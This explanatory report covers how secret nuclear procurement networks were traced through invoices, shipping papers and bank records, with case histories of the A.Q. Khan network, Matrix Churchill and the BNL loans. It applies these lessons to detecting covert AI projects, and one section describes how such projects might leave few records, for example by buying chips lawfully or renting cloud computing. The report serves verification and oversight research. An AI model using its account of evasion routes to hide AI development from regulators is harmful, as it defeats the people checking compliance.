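# Tracing covert AI projects through money and purchases: lessons from nuclear procurement networks

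## What is proliferation financing, and what records does a hidden purchase leave?

Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing money or other assets for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It includes both state budget funding for a secret enrichment plant and a bank transfer to a pump manufacturer. A young weapons programme can rarely make everything it needs at home, so it buys abroad. Each purchase leaves records with sellers, shippers, banks and governments that the programme does not control. Investigators have used such records to reconstruct secret nuclear programmes. A hidden AI project would also need money and a lot of hardware, so it might leave similar records.

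The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, notes in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) that proliferation financing has no universal definition, and uses a broad one close to that above. The duties it places on countries are narrower. In FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021), "proliferation financing risk" covers only the breach, evasion or non-application of certain targeted financial sanctions, which are orders to freeze the assets of named persons and companies and to deny them funds. A bank can check customers against a list of those names, but the check will miss a buyer who has not yet been listed.

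### Raising, moving and spending the money

*The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) divides proliferation financing into three stages. The state first raises funds, mostly from its own budget and sometimes from overseas businesses or crime. It then moves the money into the international financial system, which is simple unless the state is under sanctions, when it becomes a major challenge. Finally, its agents pay manufacturers, brokers and shippers for goods.

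The sequence looks like money laundering, but Brewer, a former financial expert on the UN panel for Iran, points out that the money follows a different path. Laundered money moves in a circle because the criminal wants it back clean, while a weapons programme's money moves in a line that ends at a reputable factory. The last payment therefore looks like ordinary industrial trade, and differs from it only in that the real customer is hidden.

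Outsiders see much more of some of the three stages than of others. Brewer describes cases collected by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. The great majority involved buying goods, and perhaps 40 percent of those also involved disguising funds. Fewer than 1 percent of all the cases covered fundraising, which tends to run through local banks, and foreign banks hold little information on it.

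How much a programme has to hide also depends on its age and on the sanctions against it. A new programme spends more of its money on foreign goods than a mature one, which spends most of its money at home on salaries and buildings. The networks that bought for India and Pakistan, which faced no UN financial sanctions, used relatively few front companies. Before 2011, Syria's main weapons research centre ordered through front companies and paid through firms in tax havens. After the United States and the European Union sanctioned many of those front companies, it gave Syrian businessmen cash to buy goods on its behalf.

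### A machine tool, from order to delivery

Suppose a weapons laboratory in a sanctioned state wants an $800,000 precision grinding machine made in Ohio. The machine is a dual-use good, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons uses, and exporting such goods often requires a licence. The laboratory would be the end user, the body that ultimately uses the goods, rather than the buyer named on the papers. No maker would knowingly sell to the laboratory, so it turns to a procurement network, the buyers, brokers, carriers and payers through which a programme obtains goods it cannot buy openly.

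An agent of the laboratory sets up two companies. The first is a front company, which has some real or apparent business and buys on behalf of a hidden customer. It sells cutting tools to local workshops from a free trade zone on the Gulf, where it has a warehouse and four employees. The second is a shell company, which has no real operations and serves to hold money or hide ownership. It consists of an entry in an island's register and a bank account. The agent is the beneficial owner of both companies, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls them, although the register shows a cousin's name.

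The front company orders the machine as if for its own use, receives it in the Gulf and sends it on to the laboratory. Transshipment means moving goods through an intermediate port or country on the way to their destination, and traders do it lawfully every day. Diversion means sending goods to a different destination or user from the one declared to the seller or the authorities. The purchase produces the following records, roughly in order.

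| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | The false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Directors, shareholders, address | Company register; the agent who formed the company; its bank | The cousin appears as owner |
| Quotation (pro forma invoice) | Goods, quantity, weight and price offered | Seller and buyer | The buyer gives a civilian purpose, such as mould-making |
| End-user statement | The buyer's declaration of who will use the machine, and for what | Seller; the licensing authority, if someone applies for a licence | The front company or a friendly workshop signs as end user |
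| Export licence | Permission for specific goods, destination and end use | Licensing authority and exporter | The network obtains it with the false statement, or picks a destination that needs none |
| Bank transfer | Payer, payee, amount, a short reference | The banks on both sides and any bank between them | The shell company pays, for "spare parts" |
| Commercial invoice and packing list | Final price; contents, weights and marks of each package | Seller, freight forwarder, customs | A second set has a vaguer description and a lower price |
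| Export declaration | Goods, value and recipient | The exporting country's government | A forwarder files the false details, perhaps unwittingly |
| Bill of lading (sea) or air waybill | The carrier's record of shipper, receiver and route | Carrier, shipper, receiver | The Gulf port appears as the end of the journey |
| Insurance certificate | Insured value and voyage | Insurer and policyholder | The policy covers the declared leg only |
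| Customs entry and warehouse receipt | Arrival and storage at the hub | The hub's customs service; the warehouse | New labels and a new invoice cover the onward leg |

Honest exporters produce most of the same documents. The International Trade Administration's *Common Export Documents*, a US government guide, describes the invoices, transport documents, declarations and licences. An older list with the same title adds the insurance certificate and the warehouse receipt.

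Real buyers have used nearly every trick in the last column. The closest parallel to the invented purchase involves a jig grinder, a very precise grinding machine, made in Connecticut. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Involved in Scheme to Export Dual-Use High Precision Jig Grinder*, a Russian company wired money to a firm in Estonia, which paid a firm in Latvia. The Latvian firm presented another Latvian firm as the end user. One of the men behind the supposed end user travelled to Connecticut in 2019 and told the sellers that the machine was for his company. The network chose Latvia because the machine needed a licence for export to Russia but not to the European Union, so there was no licence application to falsify. US and Latvian authorities stopped the machine in Riga.

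Understating a shipment's value can eliminate another record, the electronic export declaration. American exporters must file one when the goods under one classification number are worth more than $2,500, or when the shipment needs a licence. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports a US allegation that a buyer for a Russian network sent a $25,000 electronic instrument to Hamburg as a used oscilloscope worth $2,482. But Brewer counts an obviously low value among the weak signs of proliferation financing, and one reason may be that people also understate values to save import duty. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Targets Procurement Network Supplying Machine Tools to Iran* summarises an indictment alleging that Mehdi Hashemi, a dual citizen of the United States and Iran, cut the value of four machining centres from about $27,500 to $3,200 after his partner in Dubai asked him to do so to save duty.

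The onward shipment is the hardest part to follow. Free trade zones often have lighter oversight and, as FATF notes, allow traders to repackage goods and re-export them under new labels. In an example France gave FATF, a machine tool passed through three European countries in 2020, with its papers changed along the way, then went to a country in the Middle East and from there to Iran. The first export declaration would have shown only a sale between neighbouring European countries.

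A front company has trouble hiding a purchase because many different people hold the papers. It can forge an invoice for customs, but the seller still has the original quotation. If it insures the machine for its full price, the insurer has a figure that contradicts the lower value declared to customs. The carrier may also know the trade well enough to object. For example, Hashemi's partner asked him to stop using the shipping line Maersk because it did not allow transshipment to Iran. These contradictions only help an investigator who can compare two of the papers, and usually no single office has both.

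Banks are poorly placed to detect proliferation financing. With a letter of credit, a bank pays the seller in exchange for shipping documents, which it can check. In an open-account sale, the buyer wires the money directly, and the bank sees little beyond names and an amount. Brewer writes that more than half of the case studies in a 2008 FATF report involved letters of credit, compared with a small minority in the later Project Alpha collection. The goods are also hard to recognise as suspicious. According to the UN panel's data, perhaps 10 percent of shipments to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes included items on the international control lists, and the rest were largely standard industrial products.

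### Three kinds of covert AI project

A covert AI project is a large AI development effort whose backers hide its existence, size or owner from those who are entitled to know or are trying to find out. How far the methods for tracing nuclear procurement apply depends on who is hiding the project and from whom.

A project that buys chips against another country's export controls is most like the grinding machine case. The chips start in a foreign factory and cross at least one border, so most of the records in the table are held by sellers, carriers, banks and customs services that the buyer doesn't control. The buyer lies about the end user or the destination. The project itself need not be secret, since a well-known company could train its models openly and hide only where the hardware came from.

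A state that secretly broke an agreement to limit AI, which is still a hypothetical case, would leave much less evidence. The state runs the customs service, keeps the company register and supervises the banks, so it can falsify its domestic records. It might also have bought the chips lawfully, before the limit took effect or for a declared data centre, and moved them to the secret project later, in which case all the purchase records would be genuine. The more a state can make for itself, the less of its spending reaches foreign sellers and banks, as Brewer observed of mature weapons programmes. Investigators would have to work from records held abroad, such as suppliers' invoices and trading partners' export figures, or obtain a right to inspect.

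A company or private group that hides a project from its own government cannot rewrite the files of a bank, a landlord or the tax office. But its purchases may be legal, in which case it has no reason to forge anything. It may not even need to buy goods. If it rents computing power from a cloud provider, the trail consists of monthly bills. A large AI developer could probably hide the cost of a secret project in its normal spending, while a small group with no visible business would struggle to explain the same bills to its bank. Private firms hold these records, and officials would generally need legal grounds to demand them, so they would need some suspicion first.

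### Did records start the discovery, and what share was caught?

In any nuclear or AI case where investigators followed the money or the goods, one question is whether records started the discovery or only documented it afterwards. FATF's examples include both kinds. In the United Arab Emirates in 2022, a bank filed a suspicious transaction report, which banks must send to the authorities when a payment looks linked to crime or sanctions evasion. The inquiry that followed found $70 million in payments to an oil company that the authorities suspected of acting as a front for a sanctioned body. In Portugal the same year, intelligence work exposed a plan to export drone motors, probably to Russia, and customs inquiries supplied the remaining details. For the jig grinder, the Department of Justice describes the route, the payments and the sentence, but not what first raised suspicion.

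The difference matters because records are far easier to interpret once someone has supplied a name to look for. A record can expose an unknown project only if it looks wrong to someone with no prior reason for suspicion, but Brewer's *Final report* (2017) found that most governments and financial institutions were unclear about what proliferation financing looks like.

It is also hard to tell what share of the traffic the authorities caught. Hashemi's indictment describes five attempted exports, of which four appear to have succeeded. Officers in Long Beach had detained two of those four shipments, but both left the country after he gave false answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* records that a court convicted him in July 2020. By then, most of the machines were presumably in Iran. Those figures cover only one network, which the authorities did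 find. For the trade as a whole, Brewer knew of no regulator outside the United States that had tried to estimate its scale. Counting prosecutions does not fill the gap, because a country with no cases may have had no smuggling or may never have looked for it. Many EU states have only limited experience of bringing prosecutions, according to SIPRI's *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (2019).

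## How was the A.Q. Khan network uncovered?

Hashemi's indictment covers five attempted exports, whereas an order that Libya placed with Abdul Qadeer Khan came to about a million components. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had earlier bought the parts for his own country's uranium enrichment plant, and he also sold to Iran and North Korea. Hundreds of papers from one of his network's suppliers have survived, and intelligence officers have talked about the case unusually freely, so we can work out roughly who knew what and when. On that evidence, insiders and spies exposed the network, and trade and financial records mostly confirmed their reports.

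### From a list of suppliers to a sales business

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Urenco used gas centrifuges, hollow tubes that spin rapidly to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and, at high concentrations, bombs. In 1974, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs that he was translating. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

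Pakistan could not make most of what the blueprints required, so Khan also needed the list of suppliers. Many firms were happy to sell. "They literally begged us to buy their equipment," he boasted in 2001, as quoted in *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* (Broad, Sanger and Bonner, 2004). Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, although their government had asked them not to. Officials had no export ban to invoke, as *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) explains. Britain opened an inquiry when Pakistan tried to buy high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors, because the specifications suited only enrichment. The inquiry deepened suspicion of Pakistan's own programme, years before Khan began to export.

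In the mid-1980s, Khan started ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. The surplus was going to customers abroad. One writer on Khan told Broad and colleagues that Western officials had mentioned the over-ordering to him at the time and "couldn't understand why" it was happening. The over-ordering was probably the best chance anyone had to discover the export business from purchasing data alone, and the agencies missed it because they assumed that Khan was buying only for Pakistan. James Lawler, who later ran CIA operations against the network, acknowledged that "we were very slow" in an interview reported by NDTV.

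Iran became the network's first major customer in about 1987. In late 1990 Khan apparently offered Iraq a bomb design and materials from Europe, to be routed through a company he owned in Dubai. Iraqi officials suspected a sting. UN inspectors found an Iraqi memo describing the offer in 1995 but, Laufer writes, could not establish whether it was authentic. If it was, inspectors had a genuine description of the Dubai route eight years before the network fell. North Korea, which also ran its own buying operation abroad, received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

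### The Libyan order

Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, and Libya turned him down. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, traces the later dealings. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2 centrifuges, a model with a steel rotor that spins faster. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000.

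Each P-2 has roughly 100 different components, which is where the figure of a million parts comes from. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The CIA believed that Khan had charged $100 million, but when its officers mentioned this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans said they had thought it was $200 million.

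The network split the work among at least half a dozen workshops. Turkish firms assembled motors and power supplies, a South African company built the equipment for feeding gas in and drawing it out, and a Malaysian factory made stationary aluminium parts. Few people in any workshop needed to know what the parts were for. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory, organised the orders and handled the money.

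Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described the Malaysian part of the operation in a report based on factory records and on questioning Tahir. Tahir brought an order, supposedly for the oil and gas industry, to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a petroleum services group's subsidiary with about 30 permanent staff. He sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father, Friedrich, had supplied Khan since the 1970s, to supervise production. Urs Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer, and sent finished parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

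In Dubai the network relabelled the last consignment "used machinery" and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to one account that RUSI repeats, US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five containers. The contents listed in the police report add up to 25,442 parts, including 2,208 centrifuge casings. The seizure stopped about 2.5 percent of the parts in the whole order.

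### What the papers prove

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, obtained hundreds of Bikar documents in 2004 and published some of them in 2010 as *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. The Malaysian police found SCOPE's delivery papers. Evidence about payments emerged at the Tinners' trial in 2012, which Albright and Rietz attended and described in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. The table lists what the main documents show.

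| Document | Goods | People, companies and money | What it leaves open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikar delivery note, November 2001 | Aluminium blanks for P-2 motor housings | SCOPE's predecessor buys them and has them sent to a Swiss workshop; Urs Tinner is the contact | The Turkish firm that later fitted the motors | ISIS |
| Faxes, about March 2002 | Tubes of Russian origin, about 20 percent of them poor | Tinner has SCOPE complain to Bikar's manager, who asks a Swiss broker for a discount | The end user | ISIS |
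| Bikar invoice, June 2002 | Blanks for P-2 parts; high-strength tube for the rotors of the older P-1 | Billed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE | The customer behind SCOPE | ISIS |
| SCOPE delivery note, 1 August 2002 | Finished parts | Addressed to Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai; Tinner redirects it to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory | Any journey beyond Dubai | Inspector General of Police |
| SCOPE factory and shipping records, 2002–03 | 14 types of component in four consignments | Aryash Trading Company, Dubai, receives them | Delivery to Libya | Inspector General of Police |
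| Evidence on the Tinners' income | None | 25.6 million Swiss francs received, 22.5 million of it from Tahir | How much the family still had | Albright and Rietz |

The documents are more useful when compared. Police dated Tinner's full-time post at SCOPE to April 2002, but a delivery note from five months earlier already lists him as the contact. The police also described the aluminium as uncontrolled, which was true of the two grades they listed. But the June 2002 invoice includes a third, stronger grade in tube form, which is on the export control lists for nuclear dual-use goods and usually needs a licence. A licensing officer who saw that invoice would have had reason to ask questions. The note of 1 August 2002 does not fit the police account of four consignments, all to Aryash and none before December.

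Even the value of the contract is easy to get wrong. Laufer, like Breivik and Toft, gives it as $13 million, but the police figure is 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the exchange rate then. Anyone searching bank records for a matching payment would need the right figure.

The paper trail from the factory ended in Dubai. Police found no document proving that SCOPE had shipped anything to Libya, and they concluded that only Tahir and Tinner knew about the onward shipment. Police also showed photographs of the seized components to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge because other industries use similar parts. The police report concluded that nobody could draw conclusions about the parts without knowing of the secret network. The police had some reason to play down what SCOPE could have known, since the prime minister's son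 owned the parent company, according to Breivik and Toft, and American officials doubted that everyone at the factory was ignorant. But the parts were hard to identify, because an aluminium flange for a centrifuge looks much like one for an oil refinery.

At least one large payment bypassed the banks. Tahir told police that in the mid-1990s Iran paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges, and that the money arrived in Dubai as cash in two briefcases.

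### Who knew, and when

The order of events shows whether informants discovered the network or investigators reconstructed it from records once they had names to look for.

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan in the early 1970s, after he had asked technical questions unrelated to his work. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. They got their first real view of the sales network later. Albright and Hinderstein write that US intelligence had at least partly penetrated it by 2000. That April, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, noted that enrichment equipment was going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and linked the trade to Khan. The committee learned details of the network's banks and shipping companies in about 2002, when it already knew who the central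 figures were.

The agencies infiltrated and monitored the network in several ways. In an interview reported by The Tribune, Lawler said his teams had set up companies that looked like legitimate suppliers and waited for the network's buyers to approach them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, President Bush said that operatives had also followed members and recorded their conversations. Broad and colleagues reported that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory by August 2003, when the last consignment left Malaysia, and that spy satellites tracked the consignment to Dubai.

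Urs Tinner is the most likely informant at SCOPE, but it is unclear when he began. Some press accounts say 2000 or 2001. Swiss prosecutors put the start of his formal relationship with the CIA in 2003, and the Tinners' $1 million contract with a CIA front company is dated 18 June 2003. ISIS argues that his faxes from March 2002 suggest he still wanted the centrifuges to work, because they show him taking care over the quality of the tubes. That is suggestive at most, since an informant would also have had to do his job convincingly. The family had an interest in exaggerating its help, and the Swiss judges complained that the Tinners had refused to show that their cooperation contributed much.

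Malaysia began investigating SCOPE's papers only after the seizure. On 10 November 2003, five weeks after the ship was stopped at Taranto, CIA and MI6 officers visited the Malaysian police, named Tahir and the factory, and told them about the ship. Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December and opened its sites and some of its files to inspectors.

Secret work came first even in the two instances where records may deserve more credit. Officials knew which containers to remove, and an agency that poses as a supplier learns about a network from its orders, much as a real seller would. In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), Tenet, then director of the CIA, credited spies, technical intelligence and patient analysis, and mentioned no bank report or customs check. He was defending his agency that day against criticism over Iraq, so he had good reason to praise his spies, and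 the secret files may show that records played a larger part. Still, nothing made public since then points to a bank, a customs service or a licensing office as the source of the discovery.

Records mattered a great deal once the network was known. The IAEA used payment and shipping documents, along with interviews, equipment and environmental samples, to check Libya's account of the P-2 order, and judged the account "consistent" with its findings. Libya had lost much of its paperwork for a 1991 deal, so the agency said only that Libya's statements about it were "not inconsistent", the term it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim. Interviews also filled gaps in the records. Libya first said that its dealings with the network began in 1995, but in 2007 members of the network told inspectors about earlier contacts, and Libya then disclosed the 1984 meeting.

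Informants did not reveal everything, either. The consignment seized at Taranto was SCOPE's fourth, and the first three probably got through, since P-2 parts began reaching Libya in large quantities in December 2002. The BBC China was also carrying centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which the boarding party left behind. A container from the same ship reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves. Tahir claimed he sent another Turkish consignment, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. The agencies may have had better sources in Malaysia than in Turkey.

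### Why the agencies waited

The network kept trading for more than three years after the agencies infiltrated it. During that time Libya received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. British officials delayed action so the agencies could learn the network's full extent and identify its other customers. By January 2003 the officials were worried about how far Libya might get and began to think the delay was too dangerous.

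The US had long delayed acting against Khan. Laufer writes that US officials had twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the US also needed Pakistan as an ally, and Albright and Hinderstein argue that it repeatedly put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan. In an interview on WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, Douglas Frantz, a journalist who co-wrote a book about the CIA's operation, said the agency had done a brilliant job of placing sources inside the network but then failed to act on what they reported.

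The agencies could not confront Pakistan or Libya with what their informants had said without endangering the informants. Once the containers were seized, officials could show the parts without explaining how they had known where to look. The last delay may have done limited damage, since the deliveries for Libya's order of 10,000 P-2 machines included no rotating parts, and a centrifuge cannot work without them. The earlier failure probably did more damage, because Iran got its designs and first machines from Khan in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without them.

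### What happened to its members

Early publicity about the seizure warned members of the network, and investigators suspect that some of them destroyed evidence. In early 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told President Musharraf that Washington would soon go public. Pakistan detained Khan, who confessed on television on 4 February. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest, and Pakistan did not allow the IAEA to question him in person. Khan died in 2021.

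Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charging him. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, who was responsible for the gas-handling equipment, to five and a half years, of which he served two. Two of his associates in South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, served their sentences mostly under house arrest. Breivik and Toft found that eight countries had charged about fifteen people by 2007. Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people, and write that most of those at SCOPE, Bikar and the other suppliers were never prosecuted.

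The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012. The court sentenced Urs to 50 months and his brother Marco to 41, and gave their father a suspended sentence (DW, 2012). The brothers had already served their time in custody. The Swiss government, under US pressure, had ordered the destruction of most of the evidence in 2007, some 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives, but prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that the order had missed. They had also investigated money laundering but dropped that part because too much time had passed (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, *Charges filed in the Tinner case*, 2011). Because most of the financial records were gone, the judges could not establish how much the family had earned or whether any of it was still hidden.

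## What did Iraq's front companies reveal, and when did the evidence mislead?

Britain had informants inside one of Iraq's main front companies in the late 1980s, much as the CIA later had inside Khan's network. Even so, Western governments did not discover Iraq's main effort to enrich uranium until after the Gulf War of 1991. Ten years later, US agencies correctly traced an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes, but most of the agencies took it as evidence of a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

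### A toolmaker with a hidden owner

Iraq's weapons programmes bought most of their equipment abroad. *Iraq's Procurement Activities* (2007), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN body that ran the last weapons inspections there, counts more than 200 major foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks. Those figures cover only the chemical, biological and missile programmes. When supplier countries began to require licences for such exports in the mid-1980s, Iraq moved orders to countries without controls and used false end-user certificates. It also tried to buy whole companies for their technology.

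In October 1987 a firm called TMG Engineering bought a struggling machine-tool maker in Coventry, soon renamed Matrix Churchill. Matrix Churchill told Western governments that its new owners were European and Middle Eastern investors. But 89 percent of TMG belonged to the Technology and Development Group (TDG) in London, which Iraq owned, according to *Matrix Churchill Group*, one of the *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* that ISIS published in 2003. Safa al-Habobi, who led Iraq's military purchasing, chaired all three companies.

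Matrix Churchill made computer-controlled machine tools. Its licence applications described civilian uses, but the first machines went to factories making conventional weapons such as artillery rocket shells. In 1989 and early 1990 its workshops also made more than 600 centrifuge parts from Iraqi drawings.

The British government knew a good deal about the military orders because two senior company officials, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, were passing drawings and information to British intelligence. It approved most of the sales anyway because it wanted to protect its informants, feared losing Iraqi business to other European countries, and did not realise how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. Prosecutors later charged company officials with deceiving the licensing authorities. The case collapsed in November 1992, when the defence showed that the government had known the true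 purpose of the exports and had encouraged them.

American officials had warnings too. In early 1988 they approved machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for an Iraqi buyer who said they were for military repair work, including rocket cases. This was fairly close to the truth, since the buyer was an agent for Iraq's Scud missile programme, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*.

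In February 1990 the State Department warned nine governments that Nassr, an Iraqi military manufacturer, wanted glass-fibre technology for missiles and uranium enrichment. Within about four months the Commerce Department decided that technology for a glass-fibre plant, arranged through Matrix Churchill's Ohio affiliate, needed no licence. Nassr had signed the original contract, but Iraq had since replaced Nassr with TECHCORP, an organisation whose address was a post office box at the Ministry of Industry. The Commerce Department may not have known about the warning or the earlier contract, or it may have judged this grade of fibre too weak to matter. The Ohio company's files included a secret Iraqi memo of 17 February 1990 that identified TECHCORP as part of Iraq's military industry, but US officials did not seize the files until November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

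### The Atlanta loans

Iraq came out of its war with Iran heavily in debt, and few banks would lend to it. The Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), a bank owned by the Italian state, was an exception. Between February 1988 and April 1989 it agreed to lend Iraq $2.16 billion for industrial goods, according to *BNL*, another of the ISIS case studies. It had also lent more than $2 billion for farm goods since 1985. Headquarters in Rome had set limits of $100 million for farm loans and $50 million for Iraq's central bank.

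The branch paid out the industrial loans in two main ways. About $800 million went to exporters through letters of credit. Staff transferred another $800 million directly into Iraqi accounts in the United States and kept it off the books. The branch received little or no paperwork about the goods for these transfers. Sometimes it received only a fax from TDG in London listing companies and the amounts Iraq owed them. A bank examiner who found one of these faxes would not have learned from it what Iraq was buying.

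Employees exposed the scheme, and their information led US officials to raid the branch in August 1989. A judge later found that headquarters could have discovered the lending with minimal diligence, so the records would probably have exposed it if anyone had checked them. Even after the raid, BNL agreed in January 1990 to let Iraq use the remaining $600 million of credit, partly because it feared for its own profits. The Justice Department announced its indictment about 18 months after the raid, as the *Los Angeles Times* (1991) reported in *Loans to Iraq May Have Funded Arms, U.S. Alleges*.

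### The enrichment programme that everyone missed

Neither the informants nor the bank raid led anyone to Iraq's main route to bomb material. This was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), an old technique that separates uranium isotopes with electromagnetic fields. Iraq chose it in 1981 partly because the main equipment was on no supplier's nuclear export control list. *EMIS Procurement*, also from the ISIS series, shows how the buyers avoided attention:

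| Goods | What the programme needed or bought | How Iraq avoided suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage power supplies | Almost 1,500 for the first production plant | It bought about 40 in small lots from seven companies and copied some of them |
| Soft iron for magnets | More than 5,600 tonnes from six European companies | It ordered roughly shaped pieces and did the final machining at home |
| Graphite | Supplies from French and British companies | It took the grade just below nuclear quality, which needed no export permit |
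| Copper conductors | About 540 tonnes for the production separators | It had no good disguise, and the Finnish supplier apparently never raised any suspicion |
| The plant at Tarmiya | A contract worth over $100 million | It told the Yugoslav builders that the site would make heavy military equipment |

The builders at Tarmiya noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else, and guessed that a Western European company was secretly supplying the technology. A European foundry had a better clue. An Iraqi state company ordered six iron pieces from it, and at about the same time another European company ordered 28, six of which were identical to the Iraqi pieces. Someone who compared the two orders could have suspected a hidden Iraqi customer behind the larger one, but would still have needed an expert to recognise the pieces as parts of a uranium separator.

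In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a presidential inquiry into US intelligence, describes how this judgement proved wrong. After the war, defectors and other sources revealed a much larger effort. In early summer 1991 IAEA inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment components, and Iraq admitted to large enrichment programmes. But it concealed much of its centrifuge work until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected and inspectors obtained many documents.

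The British learned about Iraq's arms factories by watching Matrix Churchill, but they learned little about EMIS. By the end of 1992 inspectors had found 150 of the company's machine tools in Iraq and were looking for another 100. They linked 50 of the tools to missiles. Few if any of the tools had belonged to the centrifuge programme, although the company had made parts for it.

### How inspectors matched the records

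Iraq's defeat gave the inspectors powers that no bank or customs service had. They could search ministries, inspect bank branches and question anyone from senior managers to truck drivers. They could also ask suppliers' governments for their account of each sale. Iraq knew that the inspectors had spoken to some suppliers but didn't know which ones, so its declarations often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

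In the most productive match, inspectors identified a foreign supplier from the original packaging of some materials in Iraq. The supplier told them what types and quantities of bacterial growth media (nutrients in which microbes multiply) it had sold to Iraq. Inspectors used the figures to press Iraq, which finally disclosed parts of its offensive biological weapons programme in 1995. UNMOVIC calls such procurement data "absolutely critical" in several instances. This case is good evidence that records can help uncover a hidden programme, although the inspectors were already looking for one and could enter the warehouse.

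In March 1996 the UN Security Council approved, in resolution 1051, a permanent system for matching Iraq's reports of its purchases with reports from the suppliers' governments. The system covered listed dual-use goods, and its rules appear in a letter of 7 December 1995 from the chairman of the Council's sanctions committee. Iraq had to report each planned import to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. A joint UN and IAEA unit in New York gave the transaction a number, which Iraq passed on to the supplier. The supplier's government then reported the sale before shipment. Inspectors could tag the goods on arrival and follow them to the site where Iraq would use them. Iraq also had to keep the contracts, shipping papers and letters of credit on file. If inspectors found an unreported listed item, they were to presume that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose.

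From 1996 to 1998 inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to divert its declared imports to banned weapons. This is limited evidence that the system worked, because there may have been little diversion to detect. Post-war investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not resumed work on biological weapons. Inspectors did find listed goods that had bypassed the system. Iraq said it had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders.

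After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending their reports, but Iraq stopped, and nobody could check where the goods went. Before inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of Iraqi and foreign trading companies. It used some goods bought in this period to build a missile that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in February 2003.

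### Money outside the oil-for-food programme

From December 1996 the UN's oil-for-food programme let Iraq export oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other approved goods. The UN controlled the account that held the proceeds, so Iraq looked for income outside it. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, estimated in *Regime Finance and Procurement* (2004) that Iraq raised $10.9 billion illicitly between 1990 and 2003. About $8 billion came from trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt. Another $1.7 billion came from abusing the programme, including $228.6 million in surcharges collected from oil buyers.

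Most of the $1.7 billion was kickbacks from companies selling to Iraq, usually about 10 percent of the contract. In one version, the supplier raised its price by 10 percent and deposited that amount with a Jordanian bank as a performance bond, a guarantee that a supplier normally gets back after delivery. When the UN paid for the goods, the bank sent the bond to an Iraqi account instead. Everything except the bond's final destination could look normal, including the contract and the delivery.

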